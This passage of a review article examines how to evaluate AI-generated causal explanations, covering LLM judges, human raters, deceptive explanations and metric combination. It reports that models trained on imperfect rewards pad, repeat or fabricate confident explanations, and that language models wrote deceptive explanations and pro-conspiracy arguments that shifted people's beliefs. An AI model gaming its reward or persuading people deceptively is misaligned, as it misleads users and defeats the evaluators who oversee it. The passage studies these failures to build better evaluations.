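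A subtly wrong reference was much worse than none, because it led judges to reject correct responses. An irrelevant reference did no harm. A machine-written reference was nearly as useful as a human-written one once people had confirmed that it was correct, so most of a reference's value seems to come from having people check it.

Judges sometimes detected the errors in the wrong references and graded the responses correctly. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) treats this as a failure because the researchers had told the judges to grade against the reference, and the judges often didn't when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. Whether it is a failure depends on the instruction. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), the judge rates an answer's truthfulness under one prompt and its consistency with a supplied reference under the other. Under the second prompt,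 the judge measures agreement with the reference, as CEC does, though probably much better.

Current models could probably answer many more of the finance questions than these older judges could, so they would need references less often. But a judge will still be least reliable on the questions it can't answer, and those are often the ones on which people most want a second opinion.

### Showing the judge the evidence

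Access to the source can matter more than the choice of judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. Their balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact was 56.5% to 58.7% with only the claim, and 77.5% to 79.5% with the source as well.

One of their examples shows how a fluent answer can get past a judge. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't contain enough information to determine the cost. In three separate runs, a judge given only this answer found nothing wrong with it. When also given the passages, the same judge found that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The answer had sounded suitably cautious, and its wording didn't reveal the mistake.

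Giving a judge a reference as well as the source doesn't always help. Kumar and colleagues found that it helped on questions with a single answer. For news summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, placing a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision that the article had added. For causal explanations, a reference could help or hurt. A question with one known cause is like the single-answer questions, but many of the "why" questions that Toroghi and colleagues studied have several correct answers, and a judge might reject a true cause because the reference names another.

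Feedback from a judge that lacks necessary information can also make a model's work worse. In one experiment, a model revised its work using comments from a judge that hadn't been given the instructions, and the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the model to revise without any comments, the share rose to 87%. Anyone who uses a judge's scores to train a student model should therefore check what information the judge is given.

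### Fluent mistakes and shared mistakes

*Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims* (Marinov, 2025) tested a judge on the kind of explanations that CEC scores. Llama 3.1 8B read evidence about claims, decided whether they were true, and explained its verdicts. The same model then graded the explanations from 1 to 5 for how well they reflected the evidence. Explanations of wrong verdicts averaged 4.88, slightly higher than the 4.75 average for explanations of correct ones. Lower grades for wrong verdicts would have been reasonable, even though the grades weren't meant to measure truth, because a wrong verdict often means that the model misread the evidence. A small model grading its own work is close to the worst case. Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges passed more wrong responses when they had written the responses themselves.

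Stronger judges can be lenient too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar-exam essay that reached an acceptable answer without citing the deciding provision. One examiner gave it 1.0 for that reason. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it between 5.5 and 6.0, even though GPT-5.4 Pro noted the missing provision. But two other examiners gave it 7.0 and 8.0, so it is hard to say that the models were wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports a clearer disagreement on a Polish legal exam, where a model's grades differed substantially from the examining committee's.

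A common precaution is to use several judges. *GPBam* takes the median grade of three models from different developers. It also has them grade three control texts for each case: the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts. If the last two get good grades, the judges are rewarding legal style or relevant vocabulary.

Agreement within a panel of judges means little unless their errors are independent. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when their errors are identical. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that judges often make the same errors. Of 84 grades that one model got wrong with high confidence, the median of three other judges gave the same wrong grade in 82. A few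 of these may be errors in the human labels, as the *NewsBench* review found for its own data, but the result is a strong reason not to treat agreement among models as independent confirmation.

Researchers can correct a judge's biases statistically by collecting human labels for a sample of its grades. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such method can reduce the number of correct labels needed to less than half of what an evaluator would need without a judge.

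## What human evaluators catch and what they miss

A person who knows a subject can reject an explanation for reasons that aren't in the reference. A biologist would immediately reject the story about flooded dens, although the polar bear reference doesn't contradict it. The biologist could also point out a missing cause, or object that a true sentence about the colour of the bears' skin is irrelevant to their decline. Dembinsky and colleagues call experiments with people the gold standard for testing whether explanations help anyone, although their review covers only automatic metrics.

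However, researchers usually pay for evaluations not from biologists but from crowdworkers, who may know little about the topic. A rater who knows nothing about polar bears and has no sources must rely almost entirely on the text itself, which is all that a metric of internal coherence uses.

### What people like in an explanation

In explanation-based learning, a type of machine learning, a program often has to choose between several incomplete explanations of an example. With this problem in mind, Gick and Matwin (1991) asked people to rank explanations in *The Importance of Causal Structure and Facts in Evaluating Explanations*. The explanations differed in how well their rules formed a causal chain and in how many facts from the example they used.

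People preferred explanations that had good causal structure and used more of the facts, but the facts mattered more when the causal structure was good. This makes sense, because facts that don't connect to the outcome explain little. The flood story has both features, so it would probably rank well with anyone who didn't know about floating ice.

Other preferences are less consistent. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007) reports four experiments on how people judge competing causal explanations, and found that they preferred explanations with fewer causes, other things being equal. But the Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* describes an experiment with material from Reddit in which people preferred explanations with two causal mechanisms to those with one. Neither preference is a reliable guide to how many causes an event had.

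### Good explanations for wrong answers

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured how often explanations mislead people. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a dataset whose writers had tried to make the claims hard to verify. GPT-3.5 generated the explanations using ten Wikipedia passages about each claim, and its verdicts were right 78% of the time.

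The crowdworkers formed five groups of 16, and each group saw something different. The table shows how often they judged the claims correctly.

| What people saw | GPT-3.5's verdict was right | GPT-3.5's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

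When GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who read its explanation were less accurate than people who saw only the claim. Accuracy was 35% with the explanation alone and 43% with the passages added, but the groups were so small that this difference could be due to chance.

Across all claims, people did about equally well with the explanation (74%) and with the passages (73%), and the explanation took them 1.0 minutes per claim instead of 2.5. Based on the figures in the table, the explanation is the better aid only if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. Current models would probably be right far more often than that, so an ordinary user might reasonably prefer the explanation. But an evaluator's job is to find the wrong explanations, and for those, however rare they are, people scored 35% with the explanation and 54% with the passages.

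The crowdworkers were judging claims, not grading explanations, so people told to look for faults might have done better. When crowdworkers who saw only the explanation rejected a wrong one, the most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. For example, one claim said Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called this false, but then said he died in a Massachusetts town and was buried in a cemetery in the Bronx. ROSCOE's Self-Consistency score is designed to detect the same kind of fault.

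#### Deliberately deceptive explanations

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 589 Americans rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labeled each headline true or false, sometimes wrongly, and participants could revise their rating. About half saw only this label. The others also saw an explanation that GPT-3 had written to support it.

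A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. People also changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, but the limits of the rating scale may account for some of that difference. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it.

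The participants did resist bad logic. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically invalid if it could be true without the verdict following from it. Belief in a false headline was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid. This fits the preference for good structure that Gick and Matwin found, and it suggests that the most dangerous false explanations are the logically valid ones.

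People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. An evaluator who recruits "knowledgeable" raters should therefore test their knowledge and not just ask about it.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found similar effects with models newer than GPT-3. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The standard version had similar effects.

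Participants in the first experiment rated the arguments for the theories at 4.11 out of 5 and the arguments against them at 3.84, although an automated fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. The participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so they may have rated the model lower when it disagreed with them. Even so, using these ratings to measure argument quality would have favored the misleading arguments.

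When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the increase in belief in conspiracy theories fell to 4.6 points. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. After a conversation that corrected the false claims, people believed the theories less than they had at the start.

### Confident wording

People in those studies were deciding what to believe. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instead tested people whose task was to find errors. Five models (Command 6B, Command 52B, Falcon 40B, MPT 30B and Llama 2 13B) wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write in a cautious or an authoritative style, among others. Crowdworkers then marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller set themselves. The table shows how many texts each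 group marked as containing a factual error, excluding those in which the model refused the task.

| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Researchers found the most errors in the authoritative texts, while crowdworkers found the fewest there. Crowdworkers found errors at 57% of the researchers' rate in cautious texts, but at only 9% in authoritative ones. These ratios are rough because the two groups didn't check exactly the same texts and the researchers knew what they were testing, but neither problem is likely to explain such a large difference.

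The instructions told the crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read both texts and look for seven kinds of error.

In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked evaluators for a single overall score instead. Refusals to answer lowered that score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. In their main experiment, they also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a text seemed and its overall quality score. An overall rating of an explanation may therefore mostly reflect its style.

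*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also reports that evaluators recognised fewer errors in chatbot answers as the answers became more plausible and fluent. A student model that copies GPT-4's polished style could therefore make its own mistakes harder to spot.

### When explanations help people find errors

Explanations can help people catch wrong answers. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5's suggested answer was wrong for four of the ten. On those four, people who saw only the suggestion answered correctly 27.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for people who also saw ChatGPT-5's explanation. The explanations also made people more likely to accept the right suggestions.

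The results were different on visual puzzles. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people answer alone, then showed them a model's answer, and then an explanation, which was either a heatmap or text written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The explanations raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, but accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

A likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the question. Most causal explanations can't be checked without outside evidence.

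*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used harder problems, taken from an Indian entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. High school graduates judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of which were wrong. Each group had 25 people.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
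| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong ones by only 3.8, so it helped people tell them apart. The full reasoning helped about as much as the arguments for and against. With roughly 100 judgements of wrong answers per group, each figure in the last column also has a margin of error of about 10 points.

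Arguments for and against still look promising. They gave the lowest acceptance of wrong answers here, and in the study by Si and colleagues they gave the best accuracy when GPT-3.5's verdict was wrong. But when its verdict was right, accuracy in that study fell from 87% to 73%. GPT-3.5 had to argue for both sides, and it sometimes invented a convincing fact for the false one.

How helpful people found an explanation was a poor guide to its value. In 83% of cases, people in the study by Palod and colleagues said the one-sided arguments DeepSeek V3 wrote afterwards helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said the same of R1's actual reasoning in only 56.5% of cases. When they found R1's reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and were right 56% of the time, compared with 67% of the time when they didn't find it helpful.

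People are also poor at judging faithfulness. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

### Lay raters, experts and sources

None of these studies compared lay raters, experts and raters with sources on the same explanations, so any comparison among them is indirect. Hosking and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of expertise, but their "experts" were the researchers themselves, who took more care and had more time as well as knowing more.

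Palod and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with each problem. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was 80% with no explanation. Among those who couldn't solve the problem, accuracy was 47% with no explanation and 57% with arguments for and against. People who know a subject may therefore need an explanation least, although the group who said they knew the answer was small and people rated their own familiarity.

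*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, warns that different groups of experts may also reach different judgements. For example, a climate scientist and a wildlife biologist could reasonably disagree about whether an explanation about polar bears leaves out something important.

Sources help, but less than one might expect. On the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, people who saw the Wikipedia passages scored only five points higher than people who saw the claim alone. The passages contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims, so some people were looking for evidence that was missing. Among people who had both the passages and a wrong explanation, those who judged correctly mostly relied on the passages. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a clearer benefit from clickable sources, which made people more likely to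 rely on correct answers and less likely to rely on incorrect ones.

### Designing a human evaluation

An evaluation that asks only "How good is this explanation?" invites raters to reward style. Separate questions make it harder for a fluent text to hide a false link:

- Does the source support each event in the explanation?
- Does it support each causal link, in the direction stated?
- Is an important cause or step missing?
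- Is anything irrelevant?
- Is the explanation clear?

The reversed polar bear explanation would pass the first question and fail the second, but a single score of 3 out of 5 would not show this.

Raters can let their opinion of one quality affect their scores for others, even when each quality has its own question. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response to a different prompt. This should have lowered its score for relevance but not for factual accuracy, yet the raters marked it down for both. They seem to have formed a general impression and applied it to every question. Possible remedies are to have different people rate clarity and truth, or to ask about clarity only after the raters have checked the facts.

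Raters who check truth need the sources and enough time to read them. It probably also helps if they read the sources and decide what happened before they see the explanation. In the visual puzzles, people who were more confident in their own first answer were less likely to switch to a conflicting answer from the AI. That confidence could also lead a rater to reject a correct explanation, so raters should follow the same order for every system under comparison. If three raters each spend 2.5 minutes on every claim, checking 1,000 short claims would take about 125 hours in total.

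#### Hiding the author

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) shows why raters shouldn't know who or what wrote a text. The researchers asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. People wrote all the comments with AI assistance, but the researchers gave different groups different labels for who or what had written them.

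Human evaluators gave the fallacious comments an average score of 2.40 without a label and 3.35 with the label "written by human". Sound comments averaged about 3.84 whatever the label, so the "written by human" label removed roughly two-thirds of the gap in scores between good and bad reasoning. The labels hardly affected the scores that GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same comments.

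If raters knew that a person wrote the reference and a small model wrote the candidate, they could easily be more lenient with the reference. Developers shouldn't rate their own system's explanations because, as Dembinsky and colleagues note, they are prone to confirmation bias.

#### Agreement and accuracy

A human evaluation should report how much the raters agreed, which Cho and Choi didn't do for their medical experts. The choice of statistic matters when errors are rare. Hosking and colleagues used Gwet's AC1, which was 0.64 for factual errors. If two raters each flagged 4% of texts at random, they would agree on about 92% of the texts, mostly because neither flagged them, and their AC1 would also be about 0.92. Their Cohen's kappa would be 0, which better reflects that they agreed only by chance.

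Adding raters and taking the majority judgment makes the result worse when most of them are misled. In the study by Si and colleagues, people who read a wrong explanation judged the claim correctly 35% of the time. At that accuracy, a majority of five independent raters would be correct only 24% of the time. People who had the passages instead were correct 54% of the time, and a majority of five such raters would be correct 57% of the time.

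A stricter rule is to recheck any explanation that at least one of five raters rejects. If each rater again rejects 35% of the wrong explanations, independently of the others, this rule would catch 88% of them. But if each rater also rejects 13% of the right ones, half of those would need rechecking too. Raters tend to be misled by the same texts, so the true catch rate would be lower.

#### Planting errors for the raters

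The most direct way to measure how many errors raters catch is to include explanations known to be false. Ordinary attention checks don't measure this. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers passed one such check over 97% of the time, correctly giving the lower rating to a response that belonged to a different prompt, but similar crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors.

The result can also correct the main estimate. Suppose raters flag 35% of the planted false explanations and 5% of explanations known to be sound. If they flag 11% of a model's explanations, the share that is really false is

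$$\frac{0.11-0.05}{0.35-0.05}=0.20.$$

The raw figure would have understated the problem by almost half. With only 40 planted explanations, the 35% has a margin of error of about 15 points, so a serious evaluation needs a few hundred of them. The correction also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

Danry and colleagues had GPT-3 write honest and deceptive explanations for the same headlines. Their materials are a useful model because the two sets did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so raters couldn't use those features to identify the false explanations.

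Someone also has to check that the planted items are labeled correctly. The preprint *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) includes a trivia item that treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true. The item's deceptive explanation is that the box is bright orange. Flight recorders are bright orange, so a rater who knew this would have been marked wrong.

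## Combining alignment, fact-checking and human review

A rater who knows that flight recorders are orange can find a mistake in the answer key, whereas an alignment metric has to treat the key as correct. But people are slow, and in a fluent text they easily overlook a wrong date or a missing step. The methods are worth combining because they tend to miss different things. Alignment finds omissions and departures from the reference, and fact-checking finds false claims. Human reviewers can question things that neither method checks, such as whether the reference is right and whether the explanation answers the question at all. Muhebwa and Osman themselves suggest adding factuality checks to CEC.

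The table compares the methods on six problems, assuming a metric like CEC, a fact-checker with good sources, and reviewers who have the same sources and enough time to read them. In the last problem, the explanation is good but a check might reject it.

| Problem | Alignment | Fact-checking | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | Often misses it if the wording stays close to the reference | Usually finds it if the sources cover it | Usually finds it |
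| Reversed cause | Rarely finds it | Finds it only by testing causal links as claims | Finds it if asked about each link |
| Missing step | Finds it, though a long reference dilutes the effect | Misses it | Finds it if the reviewer knows the subject |
| True but irrelevant content | Lowers the score | Misses it, and may raise the score | Finds it |
| Wrong reference | Rewards copying the mistake | Can flag the copied mistake | Finds it if reviewers check the reference too |
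| Correct explanation unlike the reference | Wrongly gives a low score | Accepts it if the sources cover it | Accepts it |

Human review looks best here mainly because the reviewers are assumed to have sources and time. Crowdworkers without them would do much worse, especially at catching false facts.

A fact-checker can also examine the reference before anyone scores a student against it. Checking a reference once makes every later comparison with it more reliable.

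### Rules for combining the scores

Suppose an evaluator must choose between two explanations. The first copies most of the reference, but two of its ten claims are false. Its alignment is 0.96 and its claim precision, the share of its claims that the sources support, is 0.80. The second is true, but it uses different words and includes a cause that the reference omits. Its alignment is 0.74 and its claim precision is 1.00.

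| Rule | False explanation | True explanation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.88 | 0.87 | False |
| Harmonic mean | 0.87 | 0.85 | False |
| Precision of at least 0.95, then alignment | rejected | 0.74 | True |

The false explanation's average score is higher by only 0.01. Giving precision a weight of 0.53 instead of 0.50 would reverse the ranking, so the result depends on a weight that someone probably picked for convenience.

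Researchers often use the harmonic mean to stop one high score from making up for a low one. Here it favours the false explanation by slightly more than the average does, because the true explanation's scores are further apart. It also penalises low alignment as much as low precision, although the low alignment here reflects only different wording and an extra cause.

A minimum precision fits the problem better, because resemblance to a reference can't make up for a false claim. Its disadvantage is that an explanation with a precision of 0.94 gets the same result as one with a precision of 0.50.

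Reporting the two scores separately avoids having to choose a rule for combining them. A reader who sees 0.96 and 0.80 knows that the explanation resembles the reference and probably contains something false. But a developer who has to pick one explanation still needs a rule.

Averages also depend on how widely each score varies. CEC had a standard deviation of 0.017 in Muhebwa and Osman's sample. If claim precision had a standard deviation of 0.10, changes in an unweighted average of the two would mostly reflect changes in claim precision.

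Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026) provide an example with real explanations in *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*. They adjusted a model's internal activations so that it would write for particular groups, such as game developers or philosophers. A classifier scored how specific each explanation was to its group, and FActScore measured factuality. Combining these two scores raises the same problem as combining alignment with factuality, although specificity doesn't measure alignment with a reference. Nine experts also rated explanations from 1 to 5. The averages below are calculated from the first two columns.

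| Version | Specificity | Factuality | Average | Harmonic mean | Plausibility (experts) | Helpfulness (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.128 | 0.322 | 0.225 | 0.183 | 4.56 | 4.03 |
| Earlier steering method | 0.694 | 0.126 | 0.410 | 0.213 | 2.75 | 2.70 |
| New steering method | 0.442 | 0.225 | 0.334 | 0.299 | 3.87 | 3.64 |

The earlier steering method ranks first by the average, even though it produced program code for a class called "DNA" when prompted to explain DNA to game developers. The new method ranks higher by the harmonic mean, and the experts agreed that it was the better of the two steered versions.

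But the experts found the unsteered version the most plausible and the most helpful, while the harmonic mean ranks it last. Factuality alone ranks the versions as the experts did on both plausibility and helpfulness. The experts did think the new method tailored its explanations best, so the harmonic mean reflects a real difference. Three versions are very few, and the scores and ratings come from partly different questions, but a combined score can still be a worse guide to what experts find plausible and helpful than one of its parts.

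### Setting the minimum

A minimum of 0.95 makes sense only if the checker is accurate. Let *p* be the true share of correct claims, *s* the share of correct claims that the checker accepts, and *c* the share of false claims that it catches. On average it will report

$$\text{measured precision}=ps+(1-p)(1-c).$$

The GauntletScore checker accepted about 82% of supported claims and caught about 77% of unsupported ones. At those rates, entirely true explanations would have an average measured precision of 0.82, and explanations with two false claims in ten would average 0.70. Requiring a measured precision of at least 0.95 would reject most explanations of both kinds.

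The next table shows how often each explanation would pass if both had ten claims and the checker's errors were independent. The second checker is hypothetical.

| Checker | Minimum | True explanation passes | False explanation passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 82% of true claims, catches 77% of false ones | 0.95 | 14% | 1% |
| Same checker | 0.80 | 74% | 37% |
| Accepts 99% of true claims, catches 95% of false ones | 0.95 | 90% | 0.2% |

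No minimum works well with the weaker checker. Lowering the minimum to 0.80 keeps most true explanations but lets through more than a third of the false ones. An evaluator with such a checker should look more closely at explanations that fail instead of rejecting them outright.

It also matters whether the checker mostly accepts false claims or rejects true ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic verification, reports that judges grading answers against a list of criteria fail mostly by accepting too much. On science questions, one weak judge had 19.8% false positives and 4.4% false negatives. With a lenient checker like this, a high minimum does little harm because few true claims fail, but raising it can't remove a false claim the checker has already accepted.

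A fixed minimum share also becomes more lenient as explanations get longer. The reversed polar bear explanation scores 0.89 and fails a minimum of 0.95. If it had 30 claims instead of nine, and only the same link were false, it would score 0.97 and pass. A safer rule would require support for every causal link that the conclusion depends on, and apply the minimum share to the other claims.

### Why the checks must be independent

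Suppose a model has wrongly learned that melting sea ice raises the sea level and floods the bears' dens. It writes this explanation as the reference, and a student copies it, so CEC is 1.00. The same model then checks the claims from memory and accepts them all. Finally, it judges the explanation and gives it full marks, so the same mistake produces all three perfect scores.

If three checks each miss 20% of false explanations and their misses are independent, only 0.8% get past all three. A partial overlap in their misses can remove much of that benefit. Suppose a shared misconception makes all three miss the same 10% of false explanations, and each check independently misses 11% of the rest. Each still misses about 20% overall, but about 10% get past all three.

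Using models from different developers helps but doesn't guarantee independence, because they may have learned the same mistakes from similar text. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of models from other developers as a stricter standard. The researchers calibrated the panel against medical and science experts, but they don't rule out that it shares some failures with the judges under study.

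Using different information for each check is probably more useful than using a different model. A fact-checker should work from sources rather than from memory or the reference, and reviewers should reach their verdict before they see the automatic scores. The factuality check that Muhebwa and Osman propose would add little if GPT-4, which wrote their references, did it without sources.

### When the score becomes a target

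When developers use a metric to select or train models, an error the metric can't detect goes unpenalised, and it becomes more common if it tends to come with a higher score. Using the metric only to evaluate a model doesn't make the error more common.

Suppose 20% of a model's explanations are false. The model writes two for each question, a developer keeps the one that a metric scores higher, and the model learns to write like the ones kept. If the false explanation scores higher in 60% of the pairs that contain one true and one false explanation, 23% of the kept explanations are false. If the model reproduces that share and the developer repeats the process, the share reaches 64% after ten rounds. It would stay at 20% if the false explanation scored higher in only half of those pairs.

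Reinforcement learning creates a similar pressure. A model writes several answers, receives a score called a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. "Reward hacking" means raising the reward without improving what the reward was supposed to measure.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical questions, rewarding it for the weighted share of listed points that each answer covered. This reward resembles the coverage half of CEC. Coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the answers became almost four times as long, and the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. GPT-5.4 chose the new answers over the original model's only 3.1% of the time.

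A stronger judge doesn't solve this problem if the reward leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that answers became more complete but less factually correct even with stronger judges.

Similarity to human text can fail in the same way. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for writing critiques that resembled human ones. The model wrote far too many critiques when the reward measured recall, and eventually repeated identical ones when it measured F1, which also counts precision. CEC has this weakness too, since it doesn't penalise repetition.

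The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a model rewarded only for text that looks logical can learn to give a confident, fabricated explanation instead of admitting uncertainty. A metric of internal coherence would be an obvious target for this kind of reward hacking.

#### A similarity reward that seemed to work

In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) provide the best opposing evidence. They trained a model on questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams. One part of the reward was the cosine similarity between the model's explanation and one written by a tutor, minus a baseline for typical explanations. The other parts rewarded a correct final answer, the right format and the presence of written reasoning.

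Three language-model judges then compared explanations from different versions of the model. The version with the similarity reward had an Elo rating of 1554, compared with 1507 for a version that used ROUGE-L and 1467 for the starting model. Its 47-point lead over the ROUGE-L version means it would win about 57% of comparisons between the two. In a separate comparison, the similarity, ROUGE-L and judge-based rewards all led to almost the same accuracy on the final answers, about 58%.

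So a similarity reward can improve explanations, at least when other models judge them. The tutors' references were probably more reliable than most machine-written ones, and the reward for correct answers gave some protection. But nobody checked the individual claims in the explanations, so the improvement could have come with new factual errors. Pappone and colleagues acknowledge that a model could still exploit the reward.

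### Students that exploit an imperfect teacher

Distillation has a similar problem. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) define teacher hacking as a student getting closer to its teacher while getting further from the truth. The truth is normally hard to measure, so they replaced it with a third model, the "oracle". They trained a teacher on the oracle's outputs and then trained a smaller student to imitate the teacher.

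With a fixed set of teacher outputs and 50 passes through the data, the student kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. This happened on prompts the student hadn't trained on, so it wasn't ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well only on its training examples. The problem didn't appear when the teacher or the student wrote fresh responses during training, or when training stopped after one to three passes. More varied prompts also reduced it.

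Muhebwa and Osman trained their students with ten passes through a fixed set of GPT-4 explanations for at most 1,535 claims. Some of these conditions favour teacher hacking, but they don't show that it occurred. Tiapkin and colleagues used small, older models and gave the student the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, whereas Muhebwa and Osman had only GPT-4's text. If teacher hacking did occur, CEC couldn't have revealed it, because CEC measures only the distance to the teacher.

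Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, found that a student model and its teacher can agree almost perfectly on a worthless answer. In their method, the student writes an answer to a mathematics problem and the teacher predicts each next word from what the student has written so far. During training, the share of answers stuck in repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. One student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times. After enough repetitions, the teacher also predicts another one, so the two models agree.

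CEC is safer in this respect because its reference doesn't change with the student's text. The same experiments suggest that disagreement is the more useful signal. Accuracy rose from 6.9% to 14.6% after training on the 20% of positions where student and teacher disagreed most, but only to 7.2% after training on just the 60% where they agreed most.

### Whether a combination beats its parts

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tested this with a fact-checking reward. In an early experiment, their model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying he is an immigration attorney and then reciting correct facts about immigration law. The researchers therefore tried adding rewards for detail (the number of supported claims) and for relevance, which a language-model judge assessed. A different judge, GPT-4o, then compared the trained models with the original.

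| Reward | Claim precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

Adding relevance lowered precision by 1.6 points but made the answers better overall than the original model's. Adding detail improved both factual measures but made the answers less useful, because the model padded them with general facts. A combination therefore helps only if the new part penalises something the others don't.

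Ryu and colleagues also got much better results when they used the harmonic mean of coverage and precision as the reward. GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers 68.0% of the time, compared with 3.1% when the reward was coverage alone. Adding "necessary" and "factually correct" to the list of points raised the 3.1% only to 4.3%, probably because two items among many have little effect on the total. Averaging coverage and precision gave slightly higher precision than the harmonic mean (55.3% against 53.2%) but much lower coverage (26.2% against 32.5%).

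*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes another additive reward, which adds the average factuality of the reasoning steps to a reward for the correct answer. Like CEC's average, that average can be high even when one step is false.

Dalal and colleagues used five features to choose between finished explanations for causal questions. Combining the features picked the right explanation 7 to 13 percentage points more often than using the best single feature, depending on the model and dataset. The combined score had a rank correlation of 0.64 with human judgements, compared with 0.31 for a GPT-3.5 judge. However, none of the features compared the explanation with a reference or checked its facts.

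These experiments are encouraging, but none tested alignment, fact-checking and human review together. Chen and colleagues say they left out human review because of its cost.

### Cost and good explanations lost

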